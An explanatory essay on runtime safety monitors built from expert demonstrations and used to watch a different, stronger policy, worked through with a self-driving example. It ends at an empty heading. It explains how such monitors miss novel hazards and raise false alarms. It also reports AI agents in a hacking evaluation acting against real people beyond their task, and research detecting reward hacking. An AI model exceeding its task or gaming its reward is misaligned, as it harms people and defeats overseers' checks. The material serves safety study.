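# Monitors learned from one policy and used to oversee a different, stronger one

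## How a monitor's errors depend on the policy it watches

A monitor is a separate system that observes an agent and raises an alarm when something appears to be wrong. Engineers fit monitors to self-driving cars, surgical robots and drones. AI developers now also fit them to language-model agents, which browse the internet, write code and run it with little supervision. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring should reveal. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that one frontier AI agent is typically used to monitor another.

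Many monitors learn from a trusted source, such as expert human drivers or an older model with a long record, and then watch an agent that behaves differently and may be more capable. Such a monitor can flag behaviour that is safe but unfamiliar, and it can miss dangers that its source never produced. The rates of both errors depend on the agent as well as the monitor.

### A driving monitor

A policy is the rule by which an agent, human or machine, chooses actions in the situations it meets. A driver's policy turns a view of the road and a speed into movements of the wheel and pedals. Suppose a company records skilled human drivers in one city, pairing each situation with the action the driver took. Researchers call such recordings expert demonstrations. The company builds a monitor from them and installs it in a car that a neural network drives. The human experts are then the source policy,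 and the network is the supervised policy, which the monitor watches.

The monitor divides the driving into cases of a few seconds each, scores every case, and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, describes one common way to get the score. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images tends to rebuild unusual ones badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as the score.

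To test the monitor, someone must also decide which cases were truly hazardous. The company might count a case as hazardous if the car would have hit something or left the road within five seconds if nobody had stepped in. Other choices are less obvious. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a network that predicts a steering angle is always off by some amount, so anyone counting its failures must first choose how large an error counts as a failure.

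Suppose the company tests the monitor on 100,000 new cases from the expert drivers, of which 99,900 are safe and 100 are hazardous. The monitor raises an alarm in 999 of the safe cases and all 100 hazardous ones. Its false alarm rate, the share of safe cases that set off an alarm, is 1%. Its miss rate, the share of hazardous cases without an alarm, is zero, and its coverage, the share it catches, is 100%. (If the monitor can also brake, coverage means the share of hazards it prevents.) Because hazards are rare, even this excellent monitor produces about ten false alarms for every real one.

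A lower threshold catches more hazards but also causes more false alarms. Researchers often summarize a monitor's performance across all thresholds with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random hazardous case scores above a random safe one, so 50% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing monitors, but it doesn't directly measure performance at a particular threshold. Ferreira and colleagues also list the share of hazardous cases that a monitor catches when its threshold is set to accept 95% of safe ones. In the driving example, that setting would produce 4,995 false alarms per 100,000 cases.

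All these figures are averages over cases, and the cases come from somebody's driving. If π stands for the policy at the wheel, the two basic rates are:

false alarm rate under π = P_π(score above threshold | case is safe)

miss rate under π = P_π(score not above threshold | case is hazardous)

Here P_π is the probability when π is driving. The company measured both rates when the experts were driving, but has not yet measured either when the network is driving.

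### How a policy shapes the cases

A policy helps determine which situations an agent meets. A driver who brakes late sees the backs of lorries from close up more often than one who brakes early, even if both take the same road on the same afternoon. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) formalises this by defining d_π as the average distribution of situations an agent meets if it follows policy π for the length of a task. Replacing π changes d_π, even though the world works exactly as before.

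Experiments by Ross and colleagues show how large the change can be. In one, a program learned to play the video game Super Mario Bros. by imitating a near-optimal planner. When the learner played in place of the planner, at the same level of difficulty, it often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so the demonstrations never showed how to get free from right beside one. In a racing game set on a track floating in space, a learner trained only on a human expert's laps kept falling off, and adding more laps did not help. Most of the laps were alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. The experiments tested learners and did not include a monitor, but a monitor built from the same demonstrations would have had the same gap in its data.

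In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) studied the resulting mismatch between a learner's error on held-out expert data and its performance once it is in control. They attribute the mismatch to covariate shift, a change in the inputs a system meets, which grows worse when the system's decisions affect its later inputs. Safety tests have the same problem. Ferreira and colleagues cite work in which simulation exposed several safety violations that offline tests could not identify. An offline test replays fixed data, whereas in a simulation each action helps determine what comes next. So however many new recordings of its experts the driving company collects, they show only how the monitor performs under the experts' policy.

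### New policy, new environment, new kind of failure

People often confuse a change of policy with a change of environment or a change in the kind of failure, either of which can also cause a monitor to make errors. The policy changes alone when the network takes over from the experts in the same city and season. If the network keeps shorter gaps to the car ahead, the monitor has to assess close following that was rare in the recordings. The environment changes alone when the same experts drive through the first snow of the year. The kind of failure changes alone when, for example, one of the experts has a stroke at the wheel, which never happened during recording. A danger like this, of a kind absent from the monitor's training data, is called a novel hazard.

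These changes tend to occur together. For example, the network skids in snow in a way that no human driver did in the recordings, and the monitor raises no alarm. Nobody can tell from that one event which change caused the miss. To isolate the effect of the policy, a test would have the network and a human driver follow the same simulated routes in the same weather, and would count each kind of hazard separately.

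Common ways of classifying unfamiliar inputs do not separate those caused by the environment from those caused by the policy. Ferreira and colleagues sort threats to a car's vision system by how an input differs from the training data. Novelty means an object outside the categories the system knows, such as a dog when the training set had no category for dogs. Distributional shift means a known category in unfamiliar conditions or forms, such as fog, pedestrians in winter clothes or an overturned truck. This is a sensible way to organise detection methods, but it does not identify why an input is unfamiliar. The system may get an odd view of a truck because the truck has overturned, which is a change in the environment, or because the policy has driven the car too close.

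The test data that the survey describes mostly vary what the car sees, not the policy that drives it. Researchers combine image collections with different categories, corrupt images artificially, attack them deliberately, or vary the weather and light in a simulator. Good results on these tests are therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor will work with a new policy.

A new policy can also change which cases count as hazardous, which a change in the weather usually does not. A half-second gap to the car ahead is dangerous for a driver who needs a full second to react, but it may be acceptable for a network that brakes within a tenth of a second. The scene is identical, but the danger depends partly on what the driver will do next. A monitor that has correctly learned that the gap is dangerous for human drivers will raise a false alarm when the network is driving, and a better camera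 will not prevent this. Ferreira and colleagues define distributional shift as a change in the inputs while the rule that generates the labels stays the same, so their definition excludes this effect.

### How small departures accumulate

The network need not differ much from the experts to end up in different situations. Let e be the chance, at each step, that it takes an action the experts would not have taken, given that it has followed them so far. The chance that it has not departed after one step is 1 − e, after two steps (1 − e)², and after t steps (1 − e)^t. The chance of at least one departure by step t is therefore:

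1 − (1 − e)^t

With e = 0.01, this is just under 10% after 10 steps, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. The steps may be short. In Ross and colleagues' racing game, the controller adjusted the steering five times a second, so 100 steps took 20 seconds.

The underlying analysis comes from Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), which studies what happens when a learner copies an expert imperfectly. The learner's actions influence its later inputs, so its errors compound, and the paper's bound on its regret (how much worse it does than the expert) grows with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the intuition. If the learner errs with probability e at each step, its first error comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1). Suppose it never recovers, and so loses that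 step and every later one. For e = 0.01 and a task of 100 steps, it loses about 37 steps on average, compared with one if each error affected only the step on which it occurred.

Applied to the monitor, 37 is the average number of steps, out of 100, that the network would spend outside the situations the experts encountered if it never returned to them. The number is usually lower in real driving, because a car that drifts ten centimetres and returns to the middle of the lane is soon back in familiar situations. Ross and colleagues show that the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's need grow only in proportion to the length of the task if the expert could recover from an error within a few steps and the learner's error rate is measured on the situations it reaches itself. However, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that on some tasks no learner can avoid quadratic growth, even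 if it can consult the expert as it goes along, unless it has further information such as a model of how the environment responds.

Imitation learning treats every departure from the expert as an error. This assumption does not carry over to monitoring a network that drives better than the experts, because some of its departures are improvements. The formula still gives the chance that the network has left the experts' path, but not whether leaving it caused harm.

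### The total variation bound and rare hazards

If the two drivers produce nearly the same cases, one might hope that the monitor's record with the first driver will hold for the second. There is a theorem to this effect. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

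Let P be the distribution of the experts' cases and Q the distribution of the network's, with each case correctly labeled safe or hazardous. The probability that the monitor is wrong, through either a false alarm or a miss, differs between P and Q by at most the total variation distance, TV(P, Q). If that distance is 0.001, the monitor's overall error probability can be at most 0.1 percentage points higher on the network's cases than on the experts'.

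Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) prove a related result in *A theory of learning from different domains* for any classifier that moves from one setting to another. Its error in the new setting is at most the sum of its error in the old setting, a measure of the distance between the inputs in the two settings (twice the total variation distance, in their version), and a term for any change in the correct labels. They expect the last term to be small in practice, but the half-second gap suggests it may be larger when the driver changes.

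The bound is much less reassuring about misses. Suppose the experts' 100 hazards in the 100,000 test cases all came from tiredness, with cars drifting slowly out of their lanes. The network never tires, but it occasionally mistakes a pale trailer for open sky. Suppose it produces the same 99,900 safe cases as the experts and 100 hazards of this new kind. Only 0.1% of the cases have changed, so the total variation distance is 0.001. But a monitor that has learned to recognise lane drift may miss all the new hazards. Its miss rate would then rise from 0 to 100%, while its total errors would rise from 999 to 1,099 per 100,000 cases. This would raise the overall error probability from about 1.0% to 1.1%, the largest increase the theorem allows.

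In general, if a share h of the cases is hazardous under both policies, the miss rate can change by as much as TV(P, Q)/h, up to 100 percentage points. With h = 0.001, guaranteeing that it changes by no more than ten points requires TV(P, Q) to be at most 0.0001. Nobody is likely to establish that from recordings. Ben-David and colleagues note that finite samples don't permit an accurate estimate of this distance for arbitrary distributions, and that the distance is too strict anyway because it counts differences that a given type of classifier could never detect.

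They propose a narrower measure instead, estimated by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The company could do this without labelling any hazards. The harder it is to tell the network's driving from the experts', the smaller the estimated distance. But the resulting bound is still on overall error, so it can be small even when the network's rare hazards are entirely different from the experts'. The bound also includes a term for how well the best single classifier could do in both settings, which the company cannot estimate without labelled cases from the network.

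The theorem is more useful for false alarms when the total variation distance is small. Safe cases make up nearly all the driving, so the false alarm rate can change by little more than that distance. But the distance may not stay small over a long drive. Ross and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning as above to bound the gap between a learner that sometimes hands control to the expert and one that never does. Applied to the two drivers, it bounds the total variation distance at step t by the chance of at least one departure, 1 − (1 − e)^t. With e = 0.01 and t = 100 that is 0.63, so a false alarm rate of 1% could climb to about 64% under this bound. The actual increase may well be much smaller, but the company would have to let the network drive and count the alarms to find out.

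### What a stronger policy changes

A stronger policy does the task better than the source policy. Whether stronger also means safer depends on what people include in the task. If the task covers only route time and wrong turns, a network that beats human drivers on both is stronger even if it hits more cyclists.

A policy that performs better than the experts must act differently from them in some situations. Some of these differences are harmless. With sensors on all sides, the network may merge safely into gaps that people would decline, but the monitor raises an alarm because such gaps appeared in the recordings mainly just before near-collisions. A stronger policy does not always cause more false alarms, though. A network that holds its lane more steadily than people do may produce fewer unusual-looking cases than the experts did, and therefore fewer false alarms.

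The same skill can bring new hazards. A car that merges into tight gaps relies on its sensors and on the patience of the driver behind, with little margin if either fails. The experts never attempted this manoeuvre, so their driving record contains no examples of it going wrong. Other road users may also expect the car to behave like a human driver, so even a justified sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. Meanwhile, the failures that the monitor learned best, those of tired and distracted people, no longer occur. Coverage depends on the mix of hazards, so it can fall even though the network has fewer accidents overall than the experts did.

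AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents with internet access, during a test of their hacking ability, took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI counts it among several incidents across the sector in which agents under evaluation did things their operators had not intended. The incident alone doesn't show how much of the behavior was due to the agents' capability and how much to the test environment, which included internet access. A much weaker agent might not have had the skill to do the same, but checking this would require running one through the same test with the same access.

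## The view that departures from expert behaviour should raise an alarm

Operators cannot write a rule against an action they did not foresee. They can instead give the monitor a description of what trusted experts do, and the monitor raises an alarm when the supervised policy departs from it. People who favour this approach accept that some departures will be harmless, but they argue that an unfamiliar action has no safety record and should count as suspect until someone has looked at it.

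### The case for starting from good conduct

Even a simple task can go wrong in more ways than its designers would list. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) watched a single trained robot policy try to put a square on a peg. It dropped the square early or late, left it tilted in several different ways, or never picked it up. They warn that a classifier trained on some failures may not recognise others. They also mention an earlier project that needed about 2,000 runs, roughly two hours of robot time, to collect failures for a classifier. Nobody would stage road accidents or botched operations on that scale to train one for driving or surgery.

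Good conduct is much easier to record than failure. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* that hospitals can collect expert demonstrations during routine procedures, because surgeons already steer most surgical robots by hand. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) make the argument most strongly in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*. They reason that possible deviations are unlimited but expert demonstrations reliably define what is normal, so a monitor that flags every deviation covers all undesirable behaviour without anyone having to define it. They add that not every deviation is a failure, giving the example of a fly landing on the table.

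The idea is older than robot learning. Denning (1987), in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, proposed detecting break-ins by searching a computer's audit records, which log what users do, for abnormal patterns of use. Her model keeps a statistical profile of how each user normally uses files and programs, with rules for updating the profiles and flagging departures from them. If a clerk normally opened 40 files a day during office hours, opening 3,000 at three in the morning would stand out. The model does not depend on any particular weakness or type of intrusion, so it could in principle catch a new method of attack.

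In Denning's setting, a new policy takes over the account when a thief logs in with the clerk's password, and the monitor's job is to detect that change. The driving company, by contrast, replaced its human drivers on purpose, so it already knows that the policy is new. It needs to know which of the new policy's actions are dangerous.

### Measuring how unusual a state is

A state is the agent's situation at one moment, for example a car's speed and its gap to the car ahead. The most direct rule estimates how densely the experts' recordings fill each region of possible states and raises an alarm where the density is low. Density is hard to estimate when a state consists of a whole camera image, so Xu and colleagues train a neural network for the purpose. An older and simpler method assumes that the experts' states form a single cloud with the bell-shaped spread of a normal distribution. It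 then measures how far a new state lies from the middle of the cloud, using the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new state, μ is the experts' average state, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. Suppose the experts drive at 15 metres per second on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and keep a gap of 30 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 6. They leave more room at higher speeds, so the two measurements have a correlation of 0.8. Then Σ has 9 and 36 on its diagonal and 14.4 in the other two places, and the formula gives these scores:

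| Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Time to cover the gap (s) | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 18 | 36 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 18 | 24 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 12 | 36 | 3.0 | 10 |

In each of the last three rows, both measurements are one standard deviation from average, which is unremarkable for either alone. The method picks out combinations that the experts rarely produce. If the two measurements are normally distributed, D² exceeds 9.21 in 1% of expert cases, so a monitor with that threshold would flag the car that follows too closely at 18 metres per second.

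It would also flag the car in the last row, which is slower than average and leaves more room. The formula measures distance from the average in every direction, so it cannot distinguish extra caution from recklessness. It can also miss a serious hazard. A car travelling at 15 metres per second with a 30-metre gap scores zero even if it is steering towards a cyclist, because neither measurement covers cyclists. The company could add one that does, but someone would have to think of cyclists in advance, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

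Learned features avoid some of this work. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses the outputs of the second-to-last layer of the agent's own network. It fits a separate cloud to the states in which the agent chooses each action, and scores a new state by its distance to the nearest cloud. A second version, for contaminated data, fits each cloud to only the most tightly packed subset of states. This would help with expert recordings, where a few bad mistakes could otherwise stretch the cloud and make later mistakes look normal. The tests used Atari games and added random noise, deliberate distortions or images from other games. In the basic tests the policy stayed fixed and only its observations changed, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when a new policy takes over.

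### Measuring disagreement with a trusted policy

A score for states responds to a bad action only after the action has changed the state. An alternative is to measure how far the agent's choice differs from what a trusted policy would do in the same situation. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used this method to look for reward hacking, in which an agent raises the score it was trained on at the expense of what its designers wanted. Their trusted policy was a small or medium-sized model whose behaviour people had checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. The detector had to identify the problematic policies in a set of others with networks of various sizes. The environment stayed the same within each task, so this tests a change of policy.

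The agent may choose its actions partly at random. Let P be the probabilities that it gives to each action in some state, let Q be the trusted policy's probabilities in that same state, and let M be the average of the two, ½(P + Q). The Jensen-Shannon divergence is:

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the sum over actions a of P(a) log₂(P(a)/M(a)). The result is 0 when the two policies agree completely and 1 when they never choose the same action. If the trusted driver would brake with probability 0.9 and the network with probability 0.1, and both would otherwise hold their speed, the divergence is 0.53.

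Pan and colleagues scored a policy by running it 5 times in their traffic simulations and 32 times in a simulated epidemic. At regular intervals, they compared the two policies' action probabilities in the states that the untested policy had reached, and took the mean or the range of the results. One advantage over the state score is that no alarm follows if the network encounters an overturned truck for the first time and does what the trusted policy would do, because the divergence is zero.

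But the trusted policy must be able to supply an action in any state. Recordings of human drivers can't do that, so the company would need a person on call or a model trained to imitate its experts. Such a model is least reliable in states the experts never reached, as when Ross and colleagues' Super Mario player got stuck against obstacles. Those are also the states where a stronger policy is most likely to need checking.

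Harmless habits can raise the score too. If the experts pass a parked van on the left half the time and on the right the other half, and both are safe, a network that always passes on the right gets a divergence of 0.31. Better planning can have the same effect. In the epidemic simulation, a larger model imposed restrictions earlier than a smaller one, and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true objective, as Pan and colleagues defined it, included the political cost of acting before the public could see the danger. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would have welcomed the change, but the divergence doesn't depend on which objective is used.

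This method most obviously misses a hazard when the network and the trusted model make the same mistake. If both mistake a pale trailer for open sky, both drive on and the divergence is zero. Averaging can also hide a brief hazard. The traffic runs lasted 270 steps with a comparison every 10, so complete disagreement at one fatal moment would affect one of 27 comparisons and add only 0.04 to that run's mean. The range would show it more clearly. Neither the mean nor the range was reliable, as every detector with reported scores had an AUROC below 60% on at least one of five tasks.

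### Inferring what experts refuse to do

Experts can also reveal rules through the advantages they pass up. If a short cut would save every driver two minutes and nobody takes it, there may be a rule against it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) presents a procedure that uses this reasoning to infer constraints, which are states, actions or features of a situation that an agent must avoid.

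The procedure starts with a model of the environment and a simple goal, such as reaching a destination quickly. It assumes that experts pursue the goal well but not perfectly, so the probability of a route ξ with reward R(ξ) is proportional to e^R(ξ). From this, it predicts how often drivers would use each street if nothing were banned. It then discards every candidate ban that any recorded expert broke, and adds the remaining one that rules out the largest share of predicted routes. It repeats the calculation with that ban in place, and stops when another ban would barely improve the match between the predictions and the recordings.

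Suppose the model predicts that 60% of trips will cut through a square, but none of ten recorded trips does. Banning the square removes 60% of the predicted trips, so each recorded trip becomes 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as probable, and the ten together become 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500, times as probable. Banning a muddy track used by only 1% of predicted trips makes the ten trips just 11% more probable, so the procedure would ban the square long before the track.

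Scobee and Sastry point out that, without some restraint, banning everything the experts did not do would always explain the recordings best. They prevent this by adding simple bans one at a time and stopping early. The method therefore allows much unfamiliar behaviour that the state score would flag, provided the experts had little to gain from it.

The same feature can make a monitor miss hazards. In a simulated grid world, the procedure missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay in another direction and no sensible agent would have moved that way anyway. Human drivers have no reason to reverse down a motorway, so their recordings provide little evidence against it, and a monitor that relied on inferred bans might let a malfunctioning network do it. A single bad recording can also remove a valid ban, since the method requires every demonstration to respect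 it. The procedure can also cause false alarms. When 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, it correctly inferred that something was in the way, but it also placed three bans where there was no obstacle. On the road, it might ban tight gaps that a network could use safely, because human drivers could have saved time by taking them but didn't.

### Danger, lack of skill or habit

Drivers may decline a tight gap in traffic because it is dangerous for anyone, because they react too slowly to use it, or because their instructor taught them to wait. Only in the first case should the monitor hold the network to the same limit. An example that Scobee and Sastry use to explain what a constraint is also shows the problem. A speed limit may keep a car below 100 km/h, and a weak engine may keep its acceleration below 4 m/s². Their definition covers both. A car with a better engine should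 still obey the speed limit, but it doesn't need to keep its acceleration below 4 m/s².

More recordings often do not help. Suppose the experts would drive in exactly the same way under each explanation. Then the recordings D are equally probable under all of them:

P(D | danger) = P(D | lack of skill) = P(D | habit)

By Bayes' rule, seeing D does not change the relative odds of the explanations, no matter how many trips D contains.

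Differences between drivers or road conditions can help show which explanation is right. If drivers with faster reactions take gaps that others decline, lack of skill becomes a more likely explanation. If roadworks force everyone onto a side street they normally avoid, and they manage without trouble, they probably avoided it out of habit. Danger is harder to confirm from demonstrations, because experts who avoid a hazard never have the accident that would prove it exists. The company would have to ask the drivers, consult accident records or run a simulation.

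McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend the method to actions with uncertain results and estimate the experts' risk tolerance together with the constraints. This could help to distinguish a forbidden place from the margin people leave around it. For example, a driver on a windy cliff road stays well away from the edge in case of a gust, while a network that corrects its steering faster could safely drive closer to the same edge. But the estimate describes the risks the experts accepted given their own abilities, so someone still has to decide what margin suits the network.

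All three methods use one agent's behaviour as the standard for another. Rolland and colleagues claim that demonstrations reliably define normality, which is reasonable if normal means normal for the experts. This does not imply that demonstrations define what is safe for a different driver.

### Setting the threshold on held-out expert data

The company needs a threshold to turn scores into alarms, and without examples of hazards it has to choose one from good conduct alone. It builds the monitor from some of its expert recordings and scores the rest. If the rest are 10,000 cases, all safe, it can place the threshold just above the 9,900th lowest score, so that 1% of them cause false alarms. It should not set the threshold with the recordings that built the monitor, because the monitor fits those unusually well and gives them low scores, which would make the threshold too low for new cases.

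Rolland and colleagues split their demonstrations, at most a few dozen per task, into equal halves for this purpose. Small samples limit how low a false-alarm rate the threshold can guarantee. If a company has 20 held-out runs and sets the threshold at their highest score, a new run by the same experts has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of exceeding it. Reducing that chance to 1% would take at least 99 held-out runs.

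The 1% flag rate holds only for the experts' driving, however large the sample, and the network's rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. In the Mahalanobis example, suppose the network's driving varies exactly as much as the experts' but centres on a speed of 18 metres per second and a gap of 24 metres. Suppose also that the network brakes fast enough for all of its driving to be safe. The threshold of 9.21, which flags 1% of the experts' cases, would flag about 61% of the network's. The company would learn nothing about missed hazards from either rate.

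A monitor can also learn normal behaviour from experts without taking its threshold from them. Huang and colleagues train their surgical monitor on expert demonstrations but set its threshold using successful runs of the robot policy it will watch. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) similarly specifies in its problem formulation that the runs used to judge a monitor should ideally come from the policy in operation. It defines the false alarm rate over runs in which the robot completes its task, a common choice in robotics. However, a robot can complete its task unsafely, for example by delivering a cup after narrowly missing someone's hand.

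### The reply to the charge of over-caution

A monitor that treats every departure as suspect will also flag improvements. Defenders of the approach reply that the two kinds of error have very different costs. A false alarm costs a review, while a miss may cost a life. If a case has probability p of being hazardous, a review costs c, and the review would prevent a loss L, then the review is worthwhile on average when:

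p > c/L

If a review costs $10 and an accident $1 million, it pays to check any case with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being hazardous. An unfamiliar manoeuvre by an untested network could easily have a higher chance than that.

*Diff-DAgger* (2024) describes a setting where this reasoning works well. A robot learns a task with an expert standing by, and requests help when it meets something unfamiliar. An unnecessary request wastes one demonstration, but if the robot continues without help it needs, it can end up far from any situation it can handle. Some apparent false alarms may also be justified. When Xu and colleagues changed the conditions in which a real robot worked, most of their detectors flagged too many successful runs, in some cases nearly all. They observed that many of those runs were slow or jerky, and suggested that perhaps they should count as failures.

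If nothing limits the number of reviews, the cost comparison would justify reviewing every case in the driving example, familiar or not, and the company would not need a monitor. Across all cases, 1 in 1,000 is hazardous, which is already a hundred times the 1 in 100,000 needed to justify a check. The comparison also assumes that a pause does no harm. Huang and colleagues describe false alarms in surgery as disruptive, and a car that brakes sharply in traffic at every unfamiliar moment creates a new danger.

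A low threshold also doesn't help with hazards that look ordinary. The car with average speed and an average gap still scores zero as it steers towards the cyclist, so any threshold low enough to flag it would flag every other case too.

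## The view that monitors should check for the hazard itself

The car that steers towards a cyclist at average speed gets a Mahalanobis score of zero, but it is about to break the simple rule that cars must stay at least 2 metres away from cyclists. Many engineers would have the monitor check such rules directly. A rule can set a minimum distance or a top speed for a car, or list the files that a software agent may open. It describes the harm to avoid, and it applies whether or not an expert would have acted as the agent did.

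Checking for the hazard itself is attractive when a new policy takes over. A distance rule raises no alarm when the network merges safely into a gap that people would decline, as long as the car keeps its distance. It does raise one if the network mistakes a pale trailer for open sky and the car closes in, even though no human driver made that mistake. Whoever wrote the rule had to foresee collisions, but not everything that might lead to one. The monitor needs its own way of measuring distance, such as radar, because it could make the same mistake as the network if it relied on the network's view of the road.

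### Unfamiliar conditions that do no harm

Supporters of outcome rules also argue that novelty alone is a poor reason for an alarm. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the length and mass of the pole. In many of the new settings, the cart and pole moved in ways that would have been far less likely in training, yet the pole stayed up. A novelty detector would have raised an alarm each time. The network performed worse under stronger gravity and with certain pole lengths, so some alarms would have been justified. The experiment changed the environment but kept the same policy.

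Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make a similar case for image classifiers. They propose judging a monitor by how many wrong predictions it discards, and they warn that very good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety.

Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, build a research programme on this argument. They criticise what they call "detect and abstain", in which a system detects unfamiliar data and then declines to act on it. Needless flags from over-cautious medical monitors have led staff to pay less attention to alarms, which endangers patients. Declining to act is also a bad outcome when no human is there to help. Lin and Lee would rather monitor safety directly and repair the unfamiliar data so that the network can keep working. In their example, a second program picks a series of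 image corrections, such as removing noise, that bring a picture closer to the training data. This partly restored the accuracy of image classifiers. Such corrections can help with fog or a dirty lens, but they would do little for a monitor that meets an unfamiliar driver.

### The Simplex architecture

A monitor that checks for the hazard must raise the alarm while there is still time to act. The Simplex architecture handles this by pairing the monitor with a simple, trusted controller. A capable but untrusted controller normally runs the system, and the trusted one takes over when the monitor detects that the system is nearing the edge of a safe region. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the design to engineers who wanted to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of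 the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare it to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls, in which the student drives as long as the instructor can still step in.

The safe region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has yet gone wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but it will. If a car travels at speed v and can brake at a rate a, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so a state is safe only if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies:

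d ≥ v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 18.75 metres to stop. Suppose it is 20 metres from a stationary lorry and the network proposes to hold its speed for another tenth of a second. The car would then be 18.5 metres away and unable to stop in time. The monitor calculates this in advance, rejects the action, and has the trusted controller brake while the car is still 20 metres away.

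The car starts in the safe region. The monitor accepts an action only if it leaves the car in that region, and braking from inside the region also keeps the car there, so the car never leaves it, whichever policy is driving. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds for any primary controller, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they replace it. The miss rate for this one hazard is therefore zero under every policy π, which no monitor that learns from expert behaviour can guarantee. The proof assumes that the model of the car is right and that the monitor has the correct positions of the obstacles.

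The false alarm rate still depends on the policy. A driver who brakes late and hard may trigger many takeovers that one who brakes early would never trigger. The safe region also depends on what the trusted controller can do. If it can only brake, the monitor will take over 20 metres from the lorry even when the network is about to move safely into an empty lane. A stronger policy may well have more skills that the trusted controller lacks, and each such skill is a source of false alarms. Engineers can give the trusted controller more manoeuvres, but then they have more to verify. They can also make the switching rule too cautious from the start. Musau and colleagues repeat an old observation that it is easy to design a safe switching rule by always using the safety controller, but that the system may then fail to do its job.

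Musau and colleagues built a Simplex system for one-tenth-scale racing cars. Their monitor calculates every position the car could reach over a short period and switches controllers if any of these overlaps an obstacle or the possible positions of another car. They used it with several kinds of controller, including learned ones, without analysing how any of the controllers worked.

The best-known system of this type is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which monitors human pilots on F-16 fighter jets. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, and carries out the manoeuvre when further delay would soon make that path hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings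 level and pulled up, without needing to detect that the pilot was unconscious. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness values

Many rules concern a stretch of time, not just one moment. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such rules. It combines comparisons, such as "distance greater than 2 metres", with terms for "always", "eventually" and "until". A robustness value measures by what margin a behaviour satisfies or breaks a rule. *RTAMT* (2025), which presents software for calculating these values, credits the idea to Fainekos and Pappas.

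For the rule "always stay at least 2 metres away", the robustness value is the smallest distance minus 2:

ρ = min over t of d(t) − 2

Suppose a car must always stay at least 2 metres from a cyclist, and its distances at five moments are 6.0, 4.1, 2.7, 2.3 and 3.5 metres. The value is the smallest distance minus 2, which is 0.3, so the car kept the rule with 30 centimetres to spare. If the closest distance had been 1.6 metres, the value would be −0.4. "Eventually" uses the largest value instead of the smallest, so for "get back to a 30-metre gap within ten seconds" the value is the largest gap in that time minus 30. When two rules must both hold, the combined value is the smaller of the two.

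Combining rules can mix units. Lin and colleagues required the pole to stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. With the pole at 3 degrees and the cart at 2.3 units, the margins are 9 and 0.1, so the combined value is the smaller one, 0.1. Someone has to decide how many degrees count as much as one unit of distance. A rule against opening a forbidden file has no natural scale. The agent has either opened the file or not, so a robustness value gives no warning as the agent gets closer to opening it, and the monitor has to block the attempt itself.

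### Predicting violations when conditions change

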